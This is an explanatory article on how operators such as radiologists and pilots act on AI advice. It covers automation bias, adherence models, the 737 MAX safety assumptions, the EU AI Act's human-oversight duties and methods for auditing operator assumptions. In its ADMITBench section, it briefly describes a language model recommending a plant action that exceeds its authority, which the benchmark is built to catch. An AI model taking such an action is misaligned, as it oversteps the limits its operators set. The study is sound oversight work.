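# Modelling how operators use AI advice in safety-critical decisions

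## AI advice, the operator's choice and two kinds of model

An AI advisory system recommends an action or warns of a hazard, and a person then decides what to do. Pilots, control-room staff and clinicians work with such systems. For example, a patient may arrive at an emergency department at night, confused after a fall. Software marks a region on the patient's head CT scan as a possible haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull), and a clinician has minutes to act. Missing a real bleed can kill the patient, but treating one that isn't there carries its own risks and takes staff away from other patients.

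The mark is advice because nothing happens to the patient until the clinician acts. If the software paged the surgeons itself, that would be automatic action. One product can do both. Software that moves a marked scan to the top of the reading queue changes the queue automatically, but a person still has to make the diagnosis. The FDA's *Product Classification*, the US device regulator's list of product types, has an entry for such triage software, which identifies or prioritises urgent images for clinicians to review.

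CINA, a haemorrhage detector, illustrates the different roles around an AI system. Its developer is the French company Avicenna.AI. The regulator, the FDA, was an assessor, one of the bodies that judge whether a system is safe enough. It accepted CINA on 24 June 2020 as substantially equivalent to a product already on the market (FDA, 2020). The deployer, which puts a system into use, was the teleradiology programme of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, whose radiologists read scans from distant hospitals. The operator is the end user, here the radiologist who receives the advice and decides. One person can hold several of these roles. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a layered framework for human oversight, gives the example of a radiologist who corrects one wrong output and also reports the pattern of errors to the people in charge of the system.

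### From mark to action

The operator first has to notice the advice. In the FDA-cleared version, CINA flags a suspected bleed with a small pop-up and an icon beside the scan in the worklist. A radiologist in the middle of another case can miss both. The advice can also come too late. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists with access to CINA, and seven volunteered that its output was sometimes late or missing when they came to write their report.

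Next the operator has to work out what the mark means. A probability score of 70 percent might mean that 70 in 100 such scans contain a bleed, or only that this scan is more likely to contain one than scans with lower scores. A missing mark is even harder to interpret, because the software may have found nothing or may have failed to run. *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)*, a data card for the Veterans Affairs scans, records such failures on 5.48 percent of them.

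The clinician then weighs the mark against the other evidence, including their own reading of the slices, the account of the fall and earlier scans. The same data card lists calcium deposits, image artefacts and the after-effects of surgery among the causes of false marks. A clinician who knows that the patient had brain surgery last month has a reason to discount the mark, and the software may not have that information.

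After that, the clinician can accept the advice, modify it (for example, by agreeing that there is blood but correcting its location), override it, or escalate the case to a senior colleague. Overriding means either calling a marked scan clear or acting on a bleed that the software did not mark.

Gaube and colleagues treat the early part of this as signal detection, in which people pick up and interpret cues until they have enough evidence to intervene. Real readers double back and skip steps, but the stages are still worth separating because the same final act can have quite different causes. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues (2025) compared three commercial detectors with Moscow radiologists who had the AI results available, using 3,409 scans. On 305 scans the software reported a bleed and the radiologist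 did not, and the radiologist was right on 293 of them. The other 12 were real haemorrhages, most of them small, and were the only ones the radiologists missed in the sample. Khoruzhaya and colleagues report only that the radiologists did not use the AI results, for unknown reasons. The radiologists may never have opened the results, or they may have looked and disagreed. A louder alert might help in the first case but not in the second.

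### Two questions about one system

A developer-facing model helps developers and assessors build, analyse or approve a system, and the question behind it is whether the system meets its requirements. An operator model concerns a person: what will this clinician do with this output now? In symbols, it supplies

P(action | advice, other evidence, time, consequences),

the probability of each possible action given what the software recommends, what else the clinician knows, how long they have and what each outcome would cost.

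CINA did well on the developer's question. According to the clearance summary, reproduced by the medical-software firm Innolitics, Avicenna.AI ran the algorithm on 814 past scans, 255 of which contained a bleed in the judgement of three neuroradiologists. The algorithm found 91.4 percent of the bleeds (sensitivity) and correctly classified 97.5 percent of the scans without a bleed as clear (specificity), against a goal of 80 percent for each. Avicenna.AI tested the algorithm alone, without clinicians using it to read scans. The summary makes clinicians "ultimately responsible" for reviewing the full images but contains no prediction of what they will do.

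The numbers looked different in routine use. Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program*, followed CINA over 61,704 scans and found a sensitivity of 75.6 percent and a specificity of 92.1 percent. Only 2.7 percent of the scans contained a bleed, and only 21.1 percent of the marks were right. Rarity does much of the damage here. Among 10,000 scans with 270 bleeds, even the clearance figures would yield about 247 true marks and 243 false ones. The field figures yield about 204 true and 769 false. (The field study took the radiologist's report as the truth, a looser standard than three neuroradiologists, so the two sensitivities are not strictly comparable.)

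All of these are still facts about the software. A clinician who finds that four out of five marks are false will have formed some habit in response, but the accuracy figures don't show which one. The 2026 survey gives conflicting hints. Half of the radiologists (50.8 percent) trusted CINA when it agreed with them, but only two of the 65 trusted it when it contradicted their first impression, which on its own suggests that a mark would almost never change a reading. Yet 32.3 percent felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the software, and 30.8 percent agreed that frequent false alarms made them second-guess themselves. In the field study, radiologists spent an average of 9 minutes 40 seconds on scans that they found clear but CINA had marked, and 8 minutes 38 seconds on clear scans without a mark. They probably did take a second look at the marks they distrusted, although scans with artefacts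 that fool the software may take longer to read anyway.

An accurate model can also fail to improve the operator's decisions. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a randomised trial in which physicians scored 76 percent on written diagnostic cases with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. In a Swedish mammography trial from the same review, however, AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. Neither result could have been predicted from the AI's own test scores. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues on similar grounds that safety tests should measure how much safer the AI makes the work, which requires a model of how far people follow its advice and how often the person and the AI are both wrong.

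### What the operator should do and what the operator will do

Operator models are either normative or descriptive. A normative model specifies what the clinician should do, given the accuracy of the mark, the other evidence, the time and the seriousness of each mistake. It might prescribe a careful second look at every marked scan, because missing a bleed is far worse than spending another minute reading. A descriptive model predicts what the clinician will do. It might predict that at four in the morning, after a run of false alarms, the second look will last five seconds. If clinicians skip the second look, that refutes a descriptive model that predicted otherwise. It doesn't refute the normative model, unless they skip it because of a drawback that the model left out.

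An operator's choice can differ from the AI's advice even when the operator is not careless. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a decision maker finds out whether the machine was right only after acting on a case, for instance by taking a biopsy. The decision maker gets no feedback on dismissed cases, so even a perfectly rational person can keep overruling a machine that is better than they believe.

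Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's own model is about as simple as a descriptive model can be. It has one number, θ, between 0 and 1, which they call the adherence level:

actual behaviour = θ × advice + (1 − θ) × usual practice.

At θ = 1 the operator always follows the advice, and at θ = 0 the operator keeps to existing practice. The formula doesn't specify why operators deviate, but Grand-Clément and Pauphilet use it to prove that when a designer assumes perfect obedience, even rare deviations can make results arbitrarily worse than both the algorithm's plan and existing practice. This can happen because mixing a few steps of one plan into another can be worse than following either plan throughout.

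Their θ differs slightly from adherence in the ordinary sense, the probability that the operator does what the system advises, for whatever reason. Suppose a clinician working alone would treat 60 of 100 marked scans as bleeds, and θ is 0.5. With the software, the clinician follows the mark on 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80 scans. Adherence is 80 percent, but the software changed the clinician's decision on only 20 scans. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) raises the same problem with measures that count agreement as reliance.

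Whether high adherence is good depends on the advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without adequately weighing the evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which distinguishes two errors. In an omission error, the person overlooks a problem because the automation failed to detect it, as when a clinician misses a bleed that the software did not mark. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong directive, as when a clinician treats a calcium deposit as blood because the software marked it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both in an experiment with drug-safety alerts. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8 percent compared with no alerts, and incorrect decision support raised them by 86.6 percent.

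The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right on 75 percent of trials. Participants overrode it on 30.5 percent of all trials, rejecting right advice on 20.8 percent and correcting wrong advice on 9.7 percent. They rejected right advice more often partly because it was three times as common. They overrode about 28 percent of the right advice and 39 percent of the wrong advice, so they could tell the two apart a little. They relied appropriately on about 64 percent of trials, but would have done so on 75 percent by following every recommendation.

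The experiment also used several versions of the interface. With one version, people followed the AI's advice more often than with another, but they were no better at telling right advice from wrong. They followed right advice 77.4 percent of the time, up from 67.8 percent, and overrode wrong advice 35.4 percent of the time, down from 43.8 percent.

The Moscow radiologists, by contrast, disagreed with the software 354 times, counting the 49 scans where only they reported a bleed, and were right 338 times. (The experts who judged these cases had seen both the radiologists' reports and the AI results, which may have tilted the count somewhat.) Interpreting an override rate therefore requires knowing how good the operator's other evidence is.

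### Two meanings of "human in the loop"

Developers and regulators often respond to worries about AI advice by promising a human in the loop. In safety work, the phrase means that a person takes part in a decision before it takes effect. In machine learning, it commonly means that people label data or give feedback to train a model. A radiologist who outlines bleeds on last year's scans to train the next version of the software is in the loop only in the machine-learning sense, because the work isn't part of a decision about a patient's care.

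Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, want separate names for systems controlled by AI and those controlled by people. They use "human-in-the-loop" when the AI is in control and people correct or teach it, such as a video recommender that takes feedback. They call a system "AI-in-the-loop" when the person is in control. Their example is a physician who prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's injured knee and receives a software suggestion to reconsider. The physician may reply that relieving acute pain comes first, or may not have known about the diabetes and change the prescription. Accuracy is a reasonable measure for the recommender. For the physician's software, Natarajan and colleagues put more weight on its effect on the physician and on results such as the patient's health.

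A single action can involve both senses of "human in the loop". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, and point out that developers can reuse a user's interventions as training data. A clinician's override might settle the current case and also become a training label for a later model. The phrase alone does not establish that anybody had the time or information to stop a wrong recommendation.

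Research on that problem is much older than current AI. Psychologists and engineers studied it in cockpits, nuclear plants and factories, and a separate line of work examined how people take advice from other people. Mitchell and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation": the more an automated system does, the more its operator's skill and grasp of the situation fade, and the less prepared the operator is when it matters most. For example, a radiologist who has let software find the obvious bleeds for years still has to catch the subtle one it missed.

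## Checking what developers' safety documents assume about the operator

Safety documents rarely contain an operator model, but they make many claims about operators. A hazard analysis, which lists what could go wrong and what should prevent it, may count "clinician reviews the scan" as a safeguard. Instructions for use may call for "trained users". A safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, can depend on both. Both phrases are predictions about what people will do, and the documents may offer no evidence for them.

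### A failed assumption: the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show that lives can depend on such a prediction, although they involved conventional automation rather than AI advice. Software called MCAS moved the aircraft's controls itself, pushing the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. If it malfunctioned, the pilots had to notice and stop it. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, that sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

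The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's reasoning in a September 2019 report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*. Boeing had rated the hazard of MCAS activating when it shouldn't as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The rating depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with ordinary use of the controls. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away the extra force on the control column and follow their memorised procedures.

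Boeing had tested its assumption about how pilots would respond in a simulator. Engineers made the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS controls, move as it would in a false activation, but they didn't simulate the broken sensor. On the real flights, the bad sensor also set off the stick shaker (a stall warning that rattles the control column) and alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. The crews had to diagnose the problem amid these warnings, and the NTSB found that they did not respond as Boeing had assumed. A test of an assumption about operators should therefore reproduce the cause of the failure, so that its other effects occur too.

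The NTSB recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, develop better methods for validating assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures. The FAA required a redesign before the MAX returned to service. MCAS now compares two sensors, activates once per event, and cannot push the nose down further than pilots can counter with the control column. These changes mostly reduce how much the aircraft relies on its pilots. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that move critical controls without a pilot's command. The Act also set a deadline after which new airliners would need an alerting system that helps crews sort out simultaneous warnings. Congress later exempted the MAX versions still awaiting approval, on condition that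 other safety changes were made.

AMC 25.1309, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance on safety assessment for large aircraft, still allows optimistic assumptions about crews. An analyst can assume that the crew will complete a task with a probability of one if someone has evaluated the task and found it reasonable. The reliability of that assumption depends on the quality of the evaluation.

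### Extracting the assumptions

A hazard log for the haemorrhage detector might contain an entry like this invented one: "Hazard: software fails to mark a bleed. Control: radiologist reviews all images. Remaining risk: low." A reader could easily pass over it because it looks like a description of normal practice. The following procedure turns such entries into statements that somebody can check.

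1. Mark every action that the document leaves to a person. Words such as "review", "confirm", "monitor" and "intervene" are good search terms. A phrase like "alerts are acknowledged" needs special care because it hides who does the acknowledging.
2. Go through the hazards again and suppose that the operator does nothing, or follows the software blindly. If the risk rating would change, it contains an assumption about the operator, even if the document never states one.
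3. Break each assumption into parts. Does the operator have to notice the advice, understand it, answer within a certain time, or catch an error? Does the operator also need permission and a working means to override? Write each part as a sentence that could turn out to be false, with a number if the document gives one.
4. Write down the evidence, including who took part in the test, what else they had to do, and which failures the test reproduced. Accuracy figures for the software alone don't count as evidence about the operator.
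5. Suppose that the assumption is false and follow the consequences through to the harm. Then look for a single cause that would defeat several assumptions together, as the bad sensor did on the 737 MAX.
6. Name the person or organisation that must supply any missing evidence. A developer's assumption often reaches the deployer as an instruction ("ensure that users review all images"), and neither may have checked it.

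The question about permission in step 3 is easy to forget. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the EU's data-protection supervisor (EDPS) on flawed assumptions about human overseers, describes an algorithm that Poland's employment service used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A document that recorded only the advisers' formal authority would have left out these obstacles.

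The finished table for the haemorrhage detector might look like this. The ten-minute target is invented, but the evidence comes from the studies in the previous section.

| Assumption | Evidence | Consequence if false |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist notices the pop-up while reading another case. | No test of noticing. Seven of 65 surveyed radiologists volunteered that output was sometimes late or missing. | The marked scan waits in the queue. |
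| The radiologist knows that a missing mark can mean a failed run. | No test of understanding. The software failed on 5.48 percent of the Veterans Affairs scans. | A scan that the software never analysed passes for one that it found clear. |
| The radiologist opens a marked scan within ten minutes. | None. Average reading times don't show how long a marked scan waited. | Treatment starts late. |
| The radiologist finds bleeds that the software did not mark. | No usable rate from the Veterans Affairs study. | A patient goes home with a bleed. |
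| The radiologist rejects false marks. | In Moscow, radiologists were right on 293 of the 305 scans where only the software reported a bleed. | The patient gets needless treatment or a needless transfer. |
| The radiologist feels free to overrule the software. | 32.3 percent of surveyed radiologists felt legally vulnerable if they did. | Doubtful marks lead to extra scans or treatment. |

The fifth row has the best evidence, and even that comes from other products in another country. The rating "remaining risk: low" depends on the fourth row. At the field sensitivity of 75.6 percent, the software would leave about 66 of 270 bleeds unmarked in 10,000 scans. If radiologists find 95 percent of those, about three patients go undiagnosed, compared with about 13 if they find 80 percent. The Veterans Affairs field study can't show which is closer, because it recorded a bleed that both the software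 and the radiologist missed as a clear scan. A radiologist's average detection rate can't fill the gap, since the bleeds that software misses may also be the hardest for people to see.

Some assumptions about the operator are implicit in a technical feature. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a method for building safety arguments for US defence systems, suggests that explainability can control some risks by helping users avoid certain mishaps. This works only if the user reads the explanation, understands it and recognises a bad one. But in a 2021 experiment described in the EDPS briefing, in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants, accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily interpretable explanation. An explanation feature therefore needs its own row in the table, with evidence from cases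 in which the AI was wrong.

Reading the documents is also not enough, because only operators can report, for example, that nobody opens a certain screen on a night shift. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) includes interviews with each stakeholder group, end users among them, in its assessment method. It cites earlier research which found that end users are often an afterthought in responsible AI tools.

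### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, places duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, who are mostly their developers, and on deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for use must include the system's tested accuracy, circumstances that could lower it, foreseeable risks and the measures for human oversight. Where applicable, they must also help deployers interpret the output. The required performance figures all concern the system, not the people who use it.

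Article 14, on human oversight, comes closer to describing an operator. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what overseers must be able to do: understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The list resembles the column of assumptions above, but it covers only what overseers must be able to do and sets no rate at which they must succeed. The article's most specific procedure applies to remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

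Under Article 26, deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A log that records the operator's final action beside the advice would be very useful for building an operator model, but Article 26 does not require anyone to compare the two.

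None of these three articles applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review lists medical devices in the later group. If a system model is on the market before the date that applies to it, it stays exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it may limit the AI Act's requirements in those cases. A hospital buying a detector in 2027 therefore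 can't assume that the seller has met Article 14.

The Omnibus also changed two rules that bear on the assumption table. Companies now have to support their staff's "AI literacy" but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual, so compliance is weak evidence that an operator understands the advice. Under the second changed rule, software used solely for non-safety aspects of "user assistance" does not count as a safety component, but software whose failure would endanger health or safety does. A developer who classifies an advisory tool as user assistance may be assuming that the operator will make its errors harmless.

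There is no settled way for an assessor to check compliance with Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two extremes. With a checklist, the assessor confirms that overseers have been trained and warned about overtrust, and that a stop button exists. With an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly. The checklist is cheap, but a system could pass it with operators who never catch an error. The empirical test measures whether oversight works, but it takes expertise and money, and its results may not apply in another workplace or after a software update. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by testing people where the checklist leaves doubt.

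Current proposals lean towards the checklist. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which maps the law to verification methods, includes a check that a human operator can take control at any time. Another check is whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary, which an assessor could interpret as calling for real trials. A European standard on human oversight is still in preparation. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, is a draft dated September 2026. Its Serbian counterpart, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

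Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, see a related weakness in the law. The Act makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, but this focus does not adequately address design and context as causes. For example, a warning in the manual won't do much to help a radiologist who has forty scans waiting to be read.

### Medical, aviation and machine-learning standards

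Medical devices already have a usability engineering standard, IEC 62366-1, that requires manufacturers to work with users. It was published in 2015 and amended in 2020. Manufacturers must identify how mistakes in using the device could cause harm, evaluate the interface while they design it, and then evaluate the finished version, usually in a test where representative users do realistic tasks. They choose the scenarios for this final test mainly by how severe the harm could be, and they don't have to estimate how often users will make each mistake.

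A typical test would not supply a good estimate either. The FDA suggested at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users in its 2016 human-factors guidance. Suppose 15 radiologists each see one false mark and all reject it. If the true failure rate were 18 percent, all 15 would still reject it about one time in 20 (0.82^15 ≈ 0.05), so a perfect result is compatible with a fairly high failure rate. Such tests are mainly meant to find confusing screens, and they are good at that.

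In England, the standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 to the organisations that put it into use. The current versions date from 2018, and NHS England has since begun to review them. Each requires a hazard log, a clinical safety case and a Clinical Safety Officer, who must be a registered clinician. Separating the two roles helps in tracing assumptions. If a manufacturer lists "user training" as a control in its log, the hospital has to decide in its own safety case whether its night staff have had that training and whether it works. Neither standard requires a trial with users, although a trial could serve as evidence.

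In aviation, the second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team. One of its first objectives is for the applicant to list the intended end users with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise, including any assumptions about training and skill. Among the documents discussed here, this one most directly requires part of an assumption table. The paper builds on existing human-factors rules, under which manufacturers evaluate cockpit designs with crews. In November 2025 EASA followed it with a formal proposal for detailed specifications. The AI Act affects aviation only indirectly. Under the Omnibus, EU officials must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write aviation rules.

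AMLAS (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, is a guide to building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning component. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. It starts from safety requirements that an earlier analysis of the whole system has assigned to the component. For a haemorrhage detector, that might be "find 90 percent of bleeds". An engineer can follow AMLAS and show that the software meets this figure, but the figure is adequate only if the radiologist finds enough of the remaining bleeds. The assumption about how many the radiologist will find is made in the earlier analysis. Kapusta and colleagues likewise require a risk assessment but leave the choice of method to the developer.

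| Document | Version | Main addressee | Testing with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | July 2026 text; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Developer | No specific test |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Same dates | Deployer | No specific test |
| IEC 62366-1 | 2015, amended 2020 | Manufacturer | Required, usually as a usability test |
| DCB0129 | 2018 | Manufacturer | Optional evidence |
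| DCB0160 | 2018 | Deployer | Optional evidence |
| EASA concept paper | Issue 2, 2024 | Applicant for approval | Expected through existing human-factors rules |
| AMLAS | 2021 | Developer | No; tests the component |

None of these documents requires a predicted rate of correct override. A developer could comply with all of them and still have no figure for how often operators will reject a wrong recommendation. (A later section takes up the reasons why formal operator models are rare.)

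### ADMITBench: judging the recommendation

Some newer methods assess the action an AI recommends rather than its accuracy, which is an improvement but still leaves out the person who receives the recommendation. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for testing language models that advise the operators of industrial plants. It starts from the observation that a correct diagnosis can lead to a bad recommendation. For example, a model may correctly identify a loss of cooling in a chemical reactor and then propose a step that relies on a suspect flow meter or exceeds its authority.

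ADMITBench turns each recommendation into a structured record and runs it through five gates, T0 to T4. The gates check whether the record is complete, the evidence is valid, the model has understood the hazard, the action is permissible, and its physical consequences are acceptable. A recommendation that fails any gate is ineligible. "Verify", "hold" and "escalate" count as proper actions. In one distillation-column case, the model lacks the authority to adjust the plant and has to escalate the decision.

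Eligible recommendations receive a score:

A = 0.15s₁ + 0.15s₂ + 0.20s₃ + 0.30s₄ + 0.20s₅.

The first four terms grade evidence, hazard understanding, admissibility and physical consequences from 0 to 1, and the fifth grades usefulness. A recommendation graded 1 on each of the first three terms, 0.8 on consequences and 0.5 on usefulness scores 0.84, whether operators always follow it or never notice it.

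ADMITBench can simulate what happens to the plant if someone carries out the recommended action. The simulation covers a fixed period set in advance by the plant's profile, a set of files that engineers write. The profile can also define how much delay is unsafe, but an engineer needs to know how long operators take to respond to judge whether the advice leaves enough time. If the simulated action starts after one minute and operators usually need five, the recommendation may pass the gate and still come too late.

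Misra and colleagues acknowledge this. They name researchers and engineering teams as their primary audience, and write that alarm fatigue, automation bias and loss of trust need studies with operators, which their results should inform. Testing the advice first is sensible, because an inadmissible recommendation is a defect however good the operator is. But in an assumption table, a pass in ADMITBench is evidence only about the advice, so every row about the operator still needs its own evidence.

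### The Competence Shadow: modelling the engineer

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) does model a person who receives AI output, but that person is a safety engineer on the developer's side who uses AI to help write a hazard analysis. The engineer has days to think, while a control-room operator may have minutes.

In the model, an engineer reads an AI-generated list of hazards and then looks for missing ones. Siddique proposes four effects, each of which multiplies the engineer's chance of finding a hazard that the AI missed by a factor below 1. The list frames the problem and narrows what the engineer thinks of (0.8). Checking the list leaves only 30 percent of the effort for exploration (0.3). The engineer keeps only some of the findings that the AI's list lacks (0.7). Managers see how fast the AI works and cut the time available (0.6). The product of the four factors is about 0.10.

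Suppose that the engineer alone would find 85 percent of hazards and the AI alone 65 percent. If the engineer keeps everything the AI found, the expected share for the two together is

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68.

So the engineer does worse with the AI's list (68 percent) than without it (85 percent). Siddique also derives how good the AI would have to be for the arrangement to do no harm. Siddique gives this threshold as 74 percent, but the paper's own formula gives about 84 percent, which is much harder to meet.

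Siddique acknowledges that the figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The formula also assumes that the engineer's chance of finding a hazard is proportional to the effort left for exploration. This is doubtful, because the most obvious omissions may take little effort to find. Milder values would reverse the result. If the four effects together left the engineer with 70 percent of normal ability instead of 10, the pair would find about 86 percent of the hazards.

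The paper compares this with other ways of working. In one, three engineers and the AI work separately and then combine their lists, and the model gives 88 percent. The formula still gives about 88 percent with the AI's ability set to zero, so almost none of the gain over a single engineer comes from the AI. In another, the engineer finishes a first analysis before asking the AI to look for gaps. The expected result is 90 percent, because the engineer loses nothing to the AI's framing and gains any good suggestions it adds.

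The same choice arises for anyone who uses a language model to fill in an assumption table. An assessor who begins with the model's list may check its rows carefully and still never think of something it omits, such as the night-shift manager who forbids overrides. Making one's own list first takes little effort and may guard against this, though the size of the benefit is unknown. Siddique also advises assessors to find out how the engineers and the AI divided the work on a submitted hazard analysis, since a table based on careful human reasoning can look identical to a quick edit of AI output.

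## Specifying when the operator enters and which choices are open

An assumption table lists what a safety case expects of the operator, but it doesn't put those expectations in chronological order. The next step is to write down the structure of the decision, meaning who knows what at each moment and what they can do about it. Probabilities come after this step, because a prediction of how often operators will override the advice is useless if they have no time to override it.

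The handling of the fire alarm at Notre-Dame cathedral in April 2019 is an example of a bad structure. The fire detection system was not AI, but like an AI adviser, it warned a person who then had to decide what to do. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, retell the sequence from press reports. The warning reached an employee on his third day in the job and didn't give the exact location of the fire. He had to phone a guard to check the attic, a six-minute climb, and the guard went up into the wrong building. The employee then phoned his manager, who didn't answer. Over 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade.

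We can see the problem without knowing how careful the employee was. Even if everyone did everything right, confirming a fire took at least six minutes, and the system never alerted the fire brigade by itself.

### Six things to write down

1. The people who receive the advice, act on it, or can change the system.
2. What each of them sees, and when.
3. The actions open to each, including waiting and asking for help.
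4. The time limit, counted back from the moment when harm becomes unavoidable.
5. The default, meaning what happens if nobody acts.
6. Who can stop the system, and who can start it again.

Operators can't respond differently to situations that look the same to them. For example, the haemorrhage detector leaves a scan unmarked both when it finds nothing and when it fails to run. Game theorists call a group of indistinguishable situations an information set, and a decision maker can have only one rule for the whole set. Radiologists therefore can't take extra care with scans that the software never analysed unless the hospital labels those scans as unanalysed.

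The list of actions should come from operators as well as designers. *Human-Centered AI for Safe Shuttle Car Routing* (Pollard, 2026) describes software that recommends routes to drivers of coal-carrying vehicles. The first version let a driver report only one blocked passage. Users pointed out that several can be blocked at once, so Pollard let drivers report more than one. Drivers can also reject a route, but the tests don't show how they would use that option. In the second session, six participants followed the recommended route on 99.3 percent of tasks, and the few departures were mistakes or attempts to correct them.

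The relevant time limit is the time remaining once the operator has the information. In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in the United States. According to the accident report that Chiodo and colleagues cite, the car's system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before, and warned the driver 0.2 seconds before. The driver could take over at any time, but a person takes about 0.2 seconds to react, so the warning came too late to help. Safety therefore depended on the driver watching the road unaided, and the driver was looking down.

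Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort arrangements by what happens if the person does nothing. A person is a "gate" if the process can't produce its result without them, and a "switch" if it runs by itself but they can intervene. A patient using an automated insulin pump is both a switch for the background dose, which the pump adjusts while they sleep, and a gate for mealtime doses, which they have to start. They point out that a widely used scale of automation puts two very different arrangements on neighbouring steps. On one step the computer acts if the person approves, and on the next it acts unless the person vetoes in time. If the person is distracted, the computer does nothing in the first arrangement but goes ahead in the second.

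The description of an advisory system needs two default entries, one for what the software does when the operator does not respond and one for what happens in the physical process. If nobody answers an alarm adviser, the software may do nothing while the pressure in the vessel keeps rising. The operator's role also depends on which process the entry describes. A radiologist is a gate for the diagnosis but only a switch for a reading queue that the software reorders.

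### The people around the operator

The framework by Gaube and colleagues helps list the people involved. Its task layer contains the task, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation they work in. An oversight layer surrounds the task layer and has its own people, tools and rules to reduce the risks of using the AI. Everyone in the oversight layer repeats the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening.

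Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three kinds. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report before anyone acts on it. Systemic oversight looks for patterns over many cases and changes the system, the task or the organisation. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts, for example when a hospital's compliance officer orders the retraining of a model. The distinction is useful for checking a hazard log. A monthly audit can prevent future missed bleeds, but it doesn't count as a safeguard for a patient whose bleed the software missed today, because it comes too late to help them.

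The operator often belongs to both layers, using the advice and watching for its errors. Baum and Laux consider this a design problem because a person who depends on a system may lose the independence needed to judge it. Their example is an intensive-care clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has been shaped by years of using a warning system, so that even a decision to override an alert isn't fully independent. They propose having someone else review the system at another level and showing the operator where independent evidence conflicts with the advice.

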